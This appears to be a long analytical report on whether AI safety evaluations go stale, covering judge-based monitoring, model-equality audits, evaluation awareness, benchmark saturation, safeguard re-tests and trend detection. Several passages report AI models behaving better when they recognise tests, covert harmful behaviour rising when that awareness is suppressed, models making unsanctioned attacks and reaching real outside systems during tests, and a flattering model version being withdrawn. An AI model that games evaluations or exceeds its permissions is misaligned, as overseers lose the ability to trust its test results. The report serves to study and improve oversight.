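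Suppose a language model acting as judge flags 4% of 10,000 responses as failures. People check a separate random sample of 500 and find failures in 2%, while the judge flags 4% of the same sample. The judge overcounts by 2 percentage points on that sample, so the corrected estimate is 4% − 2%, or 2%. Zhang and colleagues prove that their limit on false alarms holds however bad the judge is, provided that some true labels arrive in every round. In tests that included monitoring a language model with an automated judge, they report that combining true and machine-made labels gave faster and more accurate detection than using either alone.

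The method helps less with rare failures. The judge greatly reduces the number of human labels needed only if it disagrees with people less often than the failures occur. A judge that is wrong in 1% of cases could help a lot with a failure rate of 10%, but would add almost nothing for a harm that occurs once in a million uses.

### Checking whether the model has changed

An operator can test whether the model is still the one that evaluators examined without judging its responses. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare text from an online service with text from a reference copy of the model. They send both the same prompts and measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they match. If answers from the same source resemble each other significantly more than answers from different sources, the two sources probably produce text differently.

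In simulations with 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that had been compressed to run more cheaply or altered to watermark their text. It also had a better than even chance of detecting that a model had been fine-tuned with a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The operator therefore does not have to guess which topic a change will affect. The test was weak at detecting a small reduction in numerical precision.

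Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them failed. Each audit cost less than $1. Some services differed from Meta's published model more than an entirely different model would have. A safety result for the published weights would not automatically apply to any of these 11 services.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on three "shadow" services, unofficial sellers that claim to provide access to well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave significantly different answers from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The paper cautions that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

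The test also can't distinguish a dangerous change from a harmless one, and it is designed to be run only once. An operator who ran it every week at the 1% level would have about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Shin and colleagues show that betting methods for comparing two streams of data fit into an e-detector, which would turn the audit into a continuous monitor. The operator would need to keep a copy of the tested model to supply the reference stream. A developer can do this easily, but a customer of a closed model usually can't.

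### Monitoring many things at once

A large operator might run a separate monitor for each of 200 kinds of harmful request. If each monitor receives one prompt per step and gives one false alarm per 10,000 prompts, the operator would get a false alarm about every 50 steps, and staff would soon start ignoring the alarms.

The statistical correction adds surprisingly little delay. Shin and colleagues prove that an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector, even if the series are related, so the operator can average all 200 and keep the original threshold of 10,000. If only one kind of failure becomes more common, its own detector has to reach about 2 million to bring the average to 10,000. This adds ln 200, or about 5.3, to the logarithm of that detector's threshold, and the delay in the refusal example grows from about 700 prompts to about 1,100.

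Spreading the same traffic over more categories causes a much longer delay. A monitor that receives one prompt in 200 collects 1,100 prompts only after 220,000 have arrived in total. Operators can reduce this delay by running a fixed test set with many prompts in the most dangerous categories, instead of waiting for users to supply them.

### Changes outside the data

An alarm can only respond to what the operator measures. If 50 people discover a universal jailbreak on a service with 10 million prompts a day, and each uses it ten times a day, the overall failure rate rises by 0.005 percentage points. A monitor set to detect a rise from 1% to 3% would not react. If the judge misses the harmful answers, the measured rate doesn't change. A fixed test set won't contain the new jailbreak, and a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently when the test is re-run.

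Results about dangerous capabilities are even harder to monitor, because better elicitation can make them out of date without changing the model or the average conversation. If the developer has released the weights, attackers can run the model privately, and the developer receives no data.

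## The case that re-testing cannot repair a poor test

Developers can use triggers, end dates and alarms to decide when to run a test again. Sceptics think timing matters less than whether the test was good. If a model behaved well in March because it could distinguish the test from real use, it will probably behave well when re-tested in September for the same reason.

### Bias and noise

The objection comes down to one equation:

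measured score = true value + bias + noise

The true value is what the developer wants to know, such as how often the model breaks rules in real use. Noise is the chance variation that differs from run to run, while bias is the error that returns every time. If a team averages n runs, each with noise of standard deviation σ, the expected squared error is

bias² + σ²/n

Repeating a test reduces its random error but not its bias. Suppose an agent oversteps its permissions in 5% of real tasks but in only 1% of test tasks, because it recognises most of the tests. A test with 1,000 tasks will typically give a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 1.6%. Pooling ten such tests narrows the interval to about 0.8% to 1.2%, which makes the developer more confident in an estimate that is still only a fifth of the true rate.

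Supporters of re-testing reasonably answer that a constant bias cancels out when the developer compares two results. If the true rate rose from 5% to 8% and the bias stayed at −4 points, the measured rate would rise from 1% to 4%, and the developer would still see the increase. The sceptics' case therefore depends on the bias changing as models improve.

Evaluation awareness could change the measured rate of misbehaviour. If θ is the true rate in use, r is the share of tests that the model recognises as tests, and the model never misbehaves in those, then the measured rate is θ(1 − r). The figures below are invented.

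| Model version | True rate in use | Share of tests recognised | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Second | 6% | 70% | 1.8% |
| Third | 10% | 85% | 1.5% |

The third version misbehaves two and a half times as often as the first, but its measured rate is a quarter lower. A developer who knew r could correct for this by dividing the measured rate by 1 − r, although small errors in r matter more as it rises. A measured rate of 1.5% implies a true rate of 10% if r is 85%, and 15% if r is 90%. Recognition also weakens the evidence from tests with no failures. With no failures in 3,000 tests, a developer could normally be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.1%. If the model recognised 90% of the tests, only 300 would be informative, and the limit would rise to about 1%.

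A test can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. AISI found GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in a fully simulated environment, so the true rate of such attacks may be lower.

### Evidence of evaluation awareness

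Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and described it as its most aligned model. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested it, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

Much of the evidence from that year comes from counting how often models' written reasoning mentions being in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks in Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. But the rate depends heavily on the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 1–2% for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 20.6% for some experimental models, while Apollo found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Figures from different tests therefore can't be combined to show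 a trend. They are also lower bounds, since a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing.

A joint post by Apollo and OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), offers a better sign that awareness grows with capability. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied how OpenAI's o3 and newer models reason about the situation itself, as opposed to the task. This reasoning increased during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to improve the models' capabilities. If the training that makes models more capable also makes them better at spotting tests, r will tend to rise from one release to the next, as the sceptics' argument requires.

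Li and colleagues directly measured how well 12 models recognize tests, using 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and the transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that worked well on one could do little better than chance on another. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

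The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each closed family, the newest model scored highest, with scores rising from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic. The Anthropic comparison mixes size with age, because it runs from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to the much larger Opus 4.6. The scores may partly reflect the choice of transcripts, because a larger share of the real ones were long agent sessions. But a model that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score only about 0.60.

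A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently in it. The evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from experiments that alter a model's internal signals. Hobbhahn reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. In one such experiment, according to Longterm Wiki, researchers cut the rate at which a model mentioned being in a test from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Some of that rise could be a side effect of interfering with the model, but a developer who had only repeated the ordinary test would have kept getting results near zero.

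### How tests age

A capability test can become less accurate even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. The most common reason is saturation, where models solve nearly everything in the test and the score has little room left to rise. On METR's time-horizon curve with β equal to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon solves an average of 10 out of 20 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. A model with a 32-hour horizon solves about 13, one with a 64-hour horizon 16, and one with a 512-hour horizon about 19. Going from 10 to 13 successes therefore reflects one doubling of the horizon, while going from 16 to 19 reflects three. Chance commonly moves the count by one or two.

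METR had this problem by early 2026. Cotra describes its suite as nearly saturated, with few very long tasks, and says many of those have human completion times that were estimated, not measured. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post, places the gap at tasks that take 16 hours to 5 days. It also criticizes METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools that had produced much of the previous year's practical improvement. A test that keeps its old harness while users move to better ones will increasingly understate what those users can do.

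Human timings can add another growing bias. ErnestScribbler notes that METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, and that counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%, or roughly half a doubling. The trend would change little if this affected all models equally. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizons of the best models are increasingly understated. ErnestScribbler did not have the METR data needed to check this.

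For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A computer could mark most of the older tasks, and such tasks suit the way developers now train models.

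A suite of such tasks may therefore overstate what models can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside the two companies. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. Both differences amount to more than five doublings, which is larger than any safety margin discussed so far. The comparison is rough, because Naam converted the benchmark figures from ECI scores and the companies' internal work differs from METR's tasks. Overestimating capability errs on the side of caution, whereas the errors from weak harnesses and short human timings make models look safer than they are. Nobody has shown whether the overestimate or these opposing errors are larger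 near a dangerous level of capability.

When test questions leak into training data, the model may learn the answers, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench. A model that would otherwise score 50% scores 60% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. The model may also learn what tests look like in general, which would help it recognise tests that never leaked. Running the same public test for years makes both problems more likely.

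### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic published its next report in August, and METR reviewed two parts of it.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld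 from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but redacted nothing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some of the same weaknesses among its limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also argues that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones, but that experience is weaker evidence if the earlier tests had the same bias.

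If risk is low mainly because the models can't do enough damage, that conclusion no longer holds once they can, however many alignment tests they have passed. Models may already be close to that point in at least one area. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR much more access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

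### Reducing the bias

Instead of repeating a poor test, developers can build a better one, for example from real usage. In a method that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, the tester takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI found "far lower" awareness of being tested in these tests than in its usual pre-release evaluations, and that they revealed a fault in GPT-5.1 caused by a training bug. Such tests reduce the bias from artificial prompts and the mismatch between testers' requests and those of real users.

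Tests built from real conversations can still contain clues left by the model that wrote the original replies. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine messages at the end of such conversations, and the identity of the original model still explained 8–11% of the variation in scores. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model being tested, which is easier for a developer with its own logs than for an outside evaluator. Past conversations also can't show what an agent will do with a permission that no earlier model had, and detecting very rare harms would take far more conversations than anyone could check.

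Checks on realism show how large the bias might be but do not remove it. When asked whether transcripts from a subset of the benchmarks were tests, three frontier models gave them an average score above 0.83. If a model noticed that share of tests unprompted and always behaved well in them, the measured rate of misbehaviour would be about a sixth of the true rate. This estimate overstates the problem, because models also mistake real use for tests. In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, models gave real coding sessions an average score of about 0.5. If a model also suspected a test in half of its real work, and behaved well there too, the measured rate would be about a third of the true one. Both estimates assume that models answer honestly when asked whether something is a test, which nobody has checked.

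Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, doesn't depend on the model's answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts by reading the internal signals of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. Testers who find such a signal can suppress it and rerun the test, which reduces the bias from the model's awareness of being tested, even when the model never mentions that awareness. Only people with access to the model's internals can do this. At an AUROC of 0.7, the classifier ranks three in ten pairs of test and deployment prompts in the wrong order, so testers may not find the whole signal.

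Fresh tasks that the developer keeps private reduce the bias from leakage, and harder ones also help with saturation. Neither helps if the model can still detect that it is being tested. Long tasks also require a lot of human work. Timing three people on each of 20 five-day tasks would take 300 working days, and METR's experience with AI-designed evaluations suggests that models can't yet do the design work. A developer that switches to new tasks must also run the old model on them, or it can't tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

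Incident data come from real events, so they largely avoid the problem of artificial settings, and their main error is missed incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which happened in January and wasn't found until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The larger search makes another missed case of this kind much less likely, although a Claude model may overlook some of the same things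 as the models it reviews.

### Which results suffer most

The objection is strongest against alignment evaluations. They measure how a model chooses to behave, which can change if the model knows it is being tested. A model can therefore pass because it is well behaved or because it is good at spotting tests, and the result doesn't show which. Repeating such a test every six months adds little unless the developer also makes it more realistic or suppresses the model's awareness of being tested. Comparing versions is only slightly more reliable, because this awareness seems to be rising.

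Capability evaluations are less vulnerable to a model noticing that it is being tested, because noticing doesn't give it the ability to take over a network. Failure is weaker evidence than success, since the model may have held back or the testers may have used an outdated harness. Better elicitation can fix much of this. Saturation does little harm while a model is far below the dangerous level of capability, and does the most harm when the model gets close to it.

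The objection matters least for safeguard evaluations. A filter that runs separately from the model screens a red team's request the same way it screens a criminal's, although the model's own refusals might depend on whether it suspects a test. Safeguard results become outdated mostly because someone invents a new attack. Re-testing therefore produces new evidence if it uses current attacks, but not if it repeats last year's list of forbidden prompts, especially if that list has leaked into training.

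## How long results have lasted in practice

Re-testing a sound result is worthwhile only if the result would otherwise go out of date, and researchers have recently begun to measure how fast that happens. They have studied three different questions: whether a service changes while its name stays the same, whether a model with fixed weights becomes more capable as people get better at using it, and whether findings about older models hold for newer ones. Confusing these questions leads to mistakes. For example, the rate at which published findings stop holding for newer models can't be used to predict how long a filter will keep working on a model already in service.

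### Repeated safeguard tests

Developers usually publish safeguard scores once, at launch, but the biosecurity group SecureBio now runs one safeguard test, BioTIER, repeatedly on the same models. The test has 542 biology prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them, on subjects such as obtaining live pathogens, and answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology and borderline questions. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. They counted a refusal when the developer's filter blocked the exchange or the model gave no substantive information on what the prompt asked.

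One leading model from each of four developers was tested in May and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) adds regular runs from October onwards. The table shows the four models from the summer and the two that changed most in the autumn.

| Model | Score | Before | After | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hazardous prompts refused | 46% | 74% | May to July |
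| GPT-5.5 | Hazardous prompts refused | 67% | 52% | May to July |
| Grok 4.20 | Hazardous prompts refused | 80% | 68% | May to July |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hazardous prompts refused | 95% | 95% | May to July |
| Grok 4.7 | Hazardous prompts refused | 88.5% | about 80% | Early October to early November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Permitted prompts answered | 37.3% | 56.7% | 29 October to 5 November |

The autumn changes are small enough that chance needs ruling out. If each run were an independent sample of n prompts, and p were the average of the two scores, the difference between them would have a standard error of

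√(2p(1 − p)/n)

Grok 4.7 averaged about 84% on 398 prompts, so the standard error of the difference between its two scores is 2.6 percentage points, and its fall of 8.5 points is 3.3 standard errors. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 47% on 144 prompts, which gives a standard error of 5.9 points, so its rise of 19.4 points is also 3.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 1,000 comparisons.

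That calculation understates the evidence in one respect, because both runs use the same prompts. Differences in difficulty between prompts therefore cancel out, and the true standard error is smaller. If the autumn runs also took ten independent answers to each prompt, random variation in the answers would give a standard error of at most 1.1 points for Grok and 1.9 for Claude. Grok's change would then be more than seven standard errors and Claude's about ten. But the calculation also overstates the evidence, because SecureBio tracks two scores for models from ten developers and naturally reports the largest changes. In 100 comparisons, the probability that chance alone produces at least one change of 3.3 standard errors is about 9%. The probability of two is about 0.4%, so chance is unlikely to explain both changes.

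The way the models refused is better evidence than either calculation. SecureBio traced both autumn changes to the number of requests blocked at the API, the interface through which customers' software reaches the model. A separate filter blocks those requests, so the model's weights may not have changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a larger shift of the same kind. The model itself made all of the refusals in May, but the filter made almost all of them by July. Anthropic confirmed the cause in its own case when it wrote in a November model card that it had continued to reduce its classifiers' false positives.

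Not all of these changes made a safety result stale. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts, so a launch claim about dangerous requests would still have been true after the week in which the model became much more willing to answer harmless ones. Gemini's old score was out of date, but it understated the model's protection, which is the safer error. The earlier scores for GPT-5.5 and the two Grok models overstated their protection.

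BioTIER uses direct, single-message questions without jailbreaks, and it doesn't check whether the answers are correct. Grok 4.7's lower score therefore shows that the model answers plain requests more often, but it is weak evidence of how much a determined attacker gained.

### Behaviour and capability under one name

A service's answers can change without any change in what the model can do. This distinction was central to a 2023 argument over *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

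Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version called almost everything prime and the June version called almost everything composite, so neither could really do the task. The programming result arose because the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. The marks stopped the answer from running as it stood, and the study had not checked whether the code inside was correct. The study showed that behaviour had changed a great deal in three months, but not that capability had fallen.

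Whether a change in a model's behavior invalidates a safety evaluation result depends on what the result claims. A model that stops following a required output format could disable a customer's monitoring software without affecting a finding that the model cannot design a pathogen. An automated re-test that grades the form of an answer could also wrongly show that the model has lost a dangerous capability.

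NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, tried to measure capability directly and found no change. Claude Opus 5.5 answered the same 78 mathematics and general knowledge questions every day from 24 September. The questions came from a pool of 2,336, and the model sometimes got them right and sometimes wrong, which makes them sensitive to small changes. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten.

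The test could reliably detect only a change of about 6.6 points between ten-day windows. In a separate check, NinjaHawk replaced Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5, and accuracy fell by 3.8 points with a standard error of 6.3, so even a swap of models might have gone unnoticed. The difference was clearer in the length of the answers, as Opus 5 used about 23% fewer tokens. An operator checking whether a provider has altered a model may therefore learn more from its text than from its scores. The equality test of Gao and colleagues is based on the same idea.

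The longest gap between two tests of one named model comes from a fairness audit. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. One model was a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1, a version that customers choose because it is supposed to stay the same. In September 2025, it gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money. A year later, with identical prompts, that advantage was 0.37, and an advantage for French names had fallen from 0.30 to zero. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks after that, the results barely changed.

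A joint test of all nine effects in the audit rejects the hypothesis that nothing changed over the year (p = 0.005). However, no single change is statistically significant after accounting for the small sample of 36 names. Facchini also did not record in 2025 which model the service reported using. The snapshot probably did behave differently a year later, but the main bias kept its direction and most of its size.

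### What better methods get out of a fixed model

People may learn to get more out of a model even if its developer changes nothing. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues collected the early evidence on five kinds of technique: tools, prompting methods, software that organises the model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on better data. To compare them, they estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a model with a search tool matches the score of one trained with five times as much compute, the tool has a compute-equivalent gain of five.

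Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase. A single ordinary technique could therefore take a model past the fourfold rise in effective compute that Anthropic's old policy used as a trigger. If leading developers quadruple their training compute each year, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of growth and a 20-fold gain about 26 months. The techniques were also cheap, with fine-tuning typically costing less than 1% as much as the original training.

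These figures probably overstate how much an outsider could improve a current model. They come largely from the papers that introduced the techniques, which tend to use benchmarks where the technique works well. The gains from several techniques also do not simply multiply, and developers have since trained some of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into their models.

Letting a model work longer still brings sizeable gains. AISI found improvements of up to 59% when it raised the token budget tenfold in its cyber tests. The effect seems smaller on short questions. When NinjaHawk lowered Claude Opus 5.5's reasoning effort from high to low, output fell by 62% and accuracy fell by 8.3 points (standard error 4.5). These were borderline questions, so the average effect on ordinary questions would be smaller still.

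But none of these numbers measures how quickly a result goes out of date. Testers could have used the larger token budget on the day of the test, but a result goes out of date only through methods invented later. To measure this, someone would have to repeat the same dangerous-capability test on one model, ideally with open weights, every few months, using the best tools available at the time. Nobody appears to have published such a series.

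### Whether findings carry over to newer models

Developers often withdraw a model before anyone has established how long its test results stay valid. Of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available through the same route a year later. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash about 16 months after its release, Mistral retired its model after 18 months, and a hosting company withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its standard service after less than nine months. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 34.3% of the papers that used closed models from major providers relied on at least one that had shut down. For 1,348 papers, all such models had shut down, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service. People then have to decide whether the old finding applies to the replacement.

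Queen and Zou (2026) tested this in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. Zou also co-wrote the 2023 ChatGPT study. They repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line showing how the effect changed with the models' release dates, then read off its value at 30 September 2026. Effects are scaled so that 1 means as strong as in the original paper and 0 means no effect.

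| Verdict | Findings | Examples or description |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when a user objects |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injection, judges' preference for longer answers |
| Persisting | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Judges favouring their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

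A finding counts as expired when the fitted effect is a fifth of the original or less. In 2023, for example, 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. If the effect is the share of citations that are fake, the finding expires when the fitted trend falls to 11%, which still leaves about one fake citation in nine. The newest models rarely invent citations. Because the rule applies to the trend rather than to individual models, a finding can also expire while the effect is still strong in some of them.

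Queen and Zou write that within 15 months of publication most of the findings no longer held or had become substantially weaker. Expired and weakened findings together make up 78% of the sample. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, summarizes the study as showing that most claims fail within a few months, but under the one-fifth rule, 28 of the 50 findings had not expired by September 2026.

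According to Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, the effects that disappeared lasted about 16 months on average, a separate figure from the 15 months. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the habit, while a stereotyped description of Black women lasted more than three years. The average leaves out findings that have not expired, and it is biased towards quick failures because a finding from late 2025 has had less than a year to expire.

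The same report found that about 60% of the effects were still visible two years after publication, which is a better number for estimating a typical lifetime. If the hazard is constant, this implies a rate of 0.26 a year and a half-life of 2.7 years. A reader who wanted a 90% chance that a finding still held would have to check it again after about five months, because a fair number of findings fail early even when the average life is long.

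Results differed less by topic than the individual examples suggest. Five of the nine findings about reasoning and six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception had expired, compared with 11 of the other 30. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in five. Three of the ten findings about models as judges and reviewers persisted or grew stronger, compared with eight of the other 40. Within sycophancy, newer models are much less likely to give up a correct answer under pressure, but their praise follows the user's preference more closely than before, so a single sycophancy score would hide two opposite trends.

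### Why a general finding is different from a safety result

A finding about language models in general can become outdated even if the model tested hasn't changed. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a GPT-4o result from September 2024. "GPT-4o scored 68%" stays true as a record of that date, but "large language models score 68%" can become false as the population of models changes. Turner points to a paper from April 2026 that found doctoral students outperforming "generative AI" on some exam questions, although it had tested only GPT-4o.

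*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found that across 1,845 publications comparing language models, the median model was 15.6 months old when the work appeared online. Researchers therefore often have only old models to generalise from by the time they publish, and a finding that one configuration is safe or unsafe does not necessarily hold for the next model.

The findings in Queen and Zou's sample also differ in kind from typical safety results. Most describe well-known flaws that developers had every reason to fix. Users benefit when a finding like "models cannot count letters" expires. But if "this model cannot break into a defended network" expires, the safety conclusion no longer holds, and developers may cause this unintentionally by building better programming tools. The one-fifth rule doesn't suit safety results either. Under that rule, a fivefold fall in a harmful behaviour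 would count as expiry, though a developer would consider it a success. A rise from 1% to 3% would not count as expiry, though it could invalidate a safety case.

Facchini's audit suggests that the direction of a tendency carries over to new models more reliably than its size. Founders from elite universities had an advantage in all 16 runs, across five providers and both years. But from DeepSeek's older model to its newer one, their lead in the share of founders funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while their lead in the amount received by those funded shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that most of the bias was gone.

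Claims about how well the best models perform can expire fastest. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) set its question difficulty using models available on 24 August 2026, aiming for scores between 46.9% and 74.6%. Seven weeks later, 22 of the 108 models on its public board scored above that range, and the best scored 91.6%. The benchmark still ranked models correctly, so claims about which model is stronger could stay valid longer than claims that the test is hard.

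### Validity periods by kind of result

The BioTIER re-runs allow a rough estimate for safeguards. Two of the four models tested in the summer lost more than ten points in about two months. If such a loss makes a result stale, the hazard is about 4 a year and the average result lasts three months. With only four models, however, the 95% interval for the hazard runs from 0.4 to 16 a year. Under the illustrative costs used earlier, it would be best to test about every seven months at the low end of that range, while scheduled tests would not be worthwhile at the high end.

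SecureBio's autumn data suggest a slower rate. If Grok 4.7 were the only one of ten models to weaken in a month, protections would last nine months on average, a hazard rate of about 1.3 a year. BioTIER does not include new jailbreaks, so both estimates describe how often providers loosen their own protections, not how long a filter withstands attackers who keep improving.

Alignment results have no comparable estimate, because no published series repeats a test for deception or sabotage on one unchanged configuration. The closest substitute, the fairness audit, suggests that a tendency can keep its direction for a year while its size changes by a fifth. Results can also change faster, as when the elite advantage in Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks. The service ran at two very different speeds during the second audit, so the way Anthropic served the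 model may explain some of the rise. A single update can also invalidate a result immediately, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

Among dangerous-capability results, only findings that a model failed are at risk, because they hold only until someone elicits more capability from the same weights. Those gains can be large, but it is unclear how soon after a test they arrive. Scores on 78 questions stayed steady for a month, but the method of asking was fixed, so they don't help answer this. No one has yet measured how long the claim that a released model cannot do something dangerous stays valid.

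## Whether faster AI progress can be detected before results expire

A safety conclusion that covers a developer's future models lasts only as long as its safety margin, and faster progress uses up that margin sooner. A developer who notices the speedup in time can bring the next test forward. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress to estimate how long it would take to detect.

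### A simulated doubling

The index comes from one equation. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, and 73% when it is one unit higher and α_b is 1. Models and benchmarks share a scale, so researchers can join results from easy old benchmarks to results from hard new ones.

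The simulation used this equation to generate data and then tried to find the acceleration in them:

1. Let the capability of new models rise along a straight line and double its slope at a chosen date, such as the start of 2027. Benchmark difficulty keeps rising at the old rate.
2. Scatter models around the line with random noise. One example has 600 models over ten years.
3. Give each model scores on a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks, and drop scores near 0 or 100%.
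4. Hide the true capabilities and estimate them from the scores.
5. Fit a line with one bend to the leading models, letting the data choose where it bends. Raise an alarm if the slope after the bend exceeds the slope before it by more than a set ratio.

This procedure detected the doubling about three months after it began. The delay depended mainly on noise. Raising the noise from half its baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

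Real scores may be noisier than the simulated ones. In the paper's example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 capability units, or about five weeks of progress at the average pace of the best models. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard deviation of about 2 ECI points, or seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The simulation also assumes that the equation is right, but real models from different developers have different strengths.

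False alarms were common. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the procedure still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled. Even if the procedure catches every real doubling, an alarm raises that probability only to

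0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 23%

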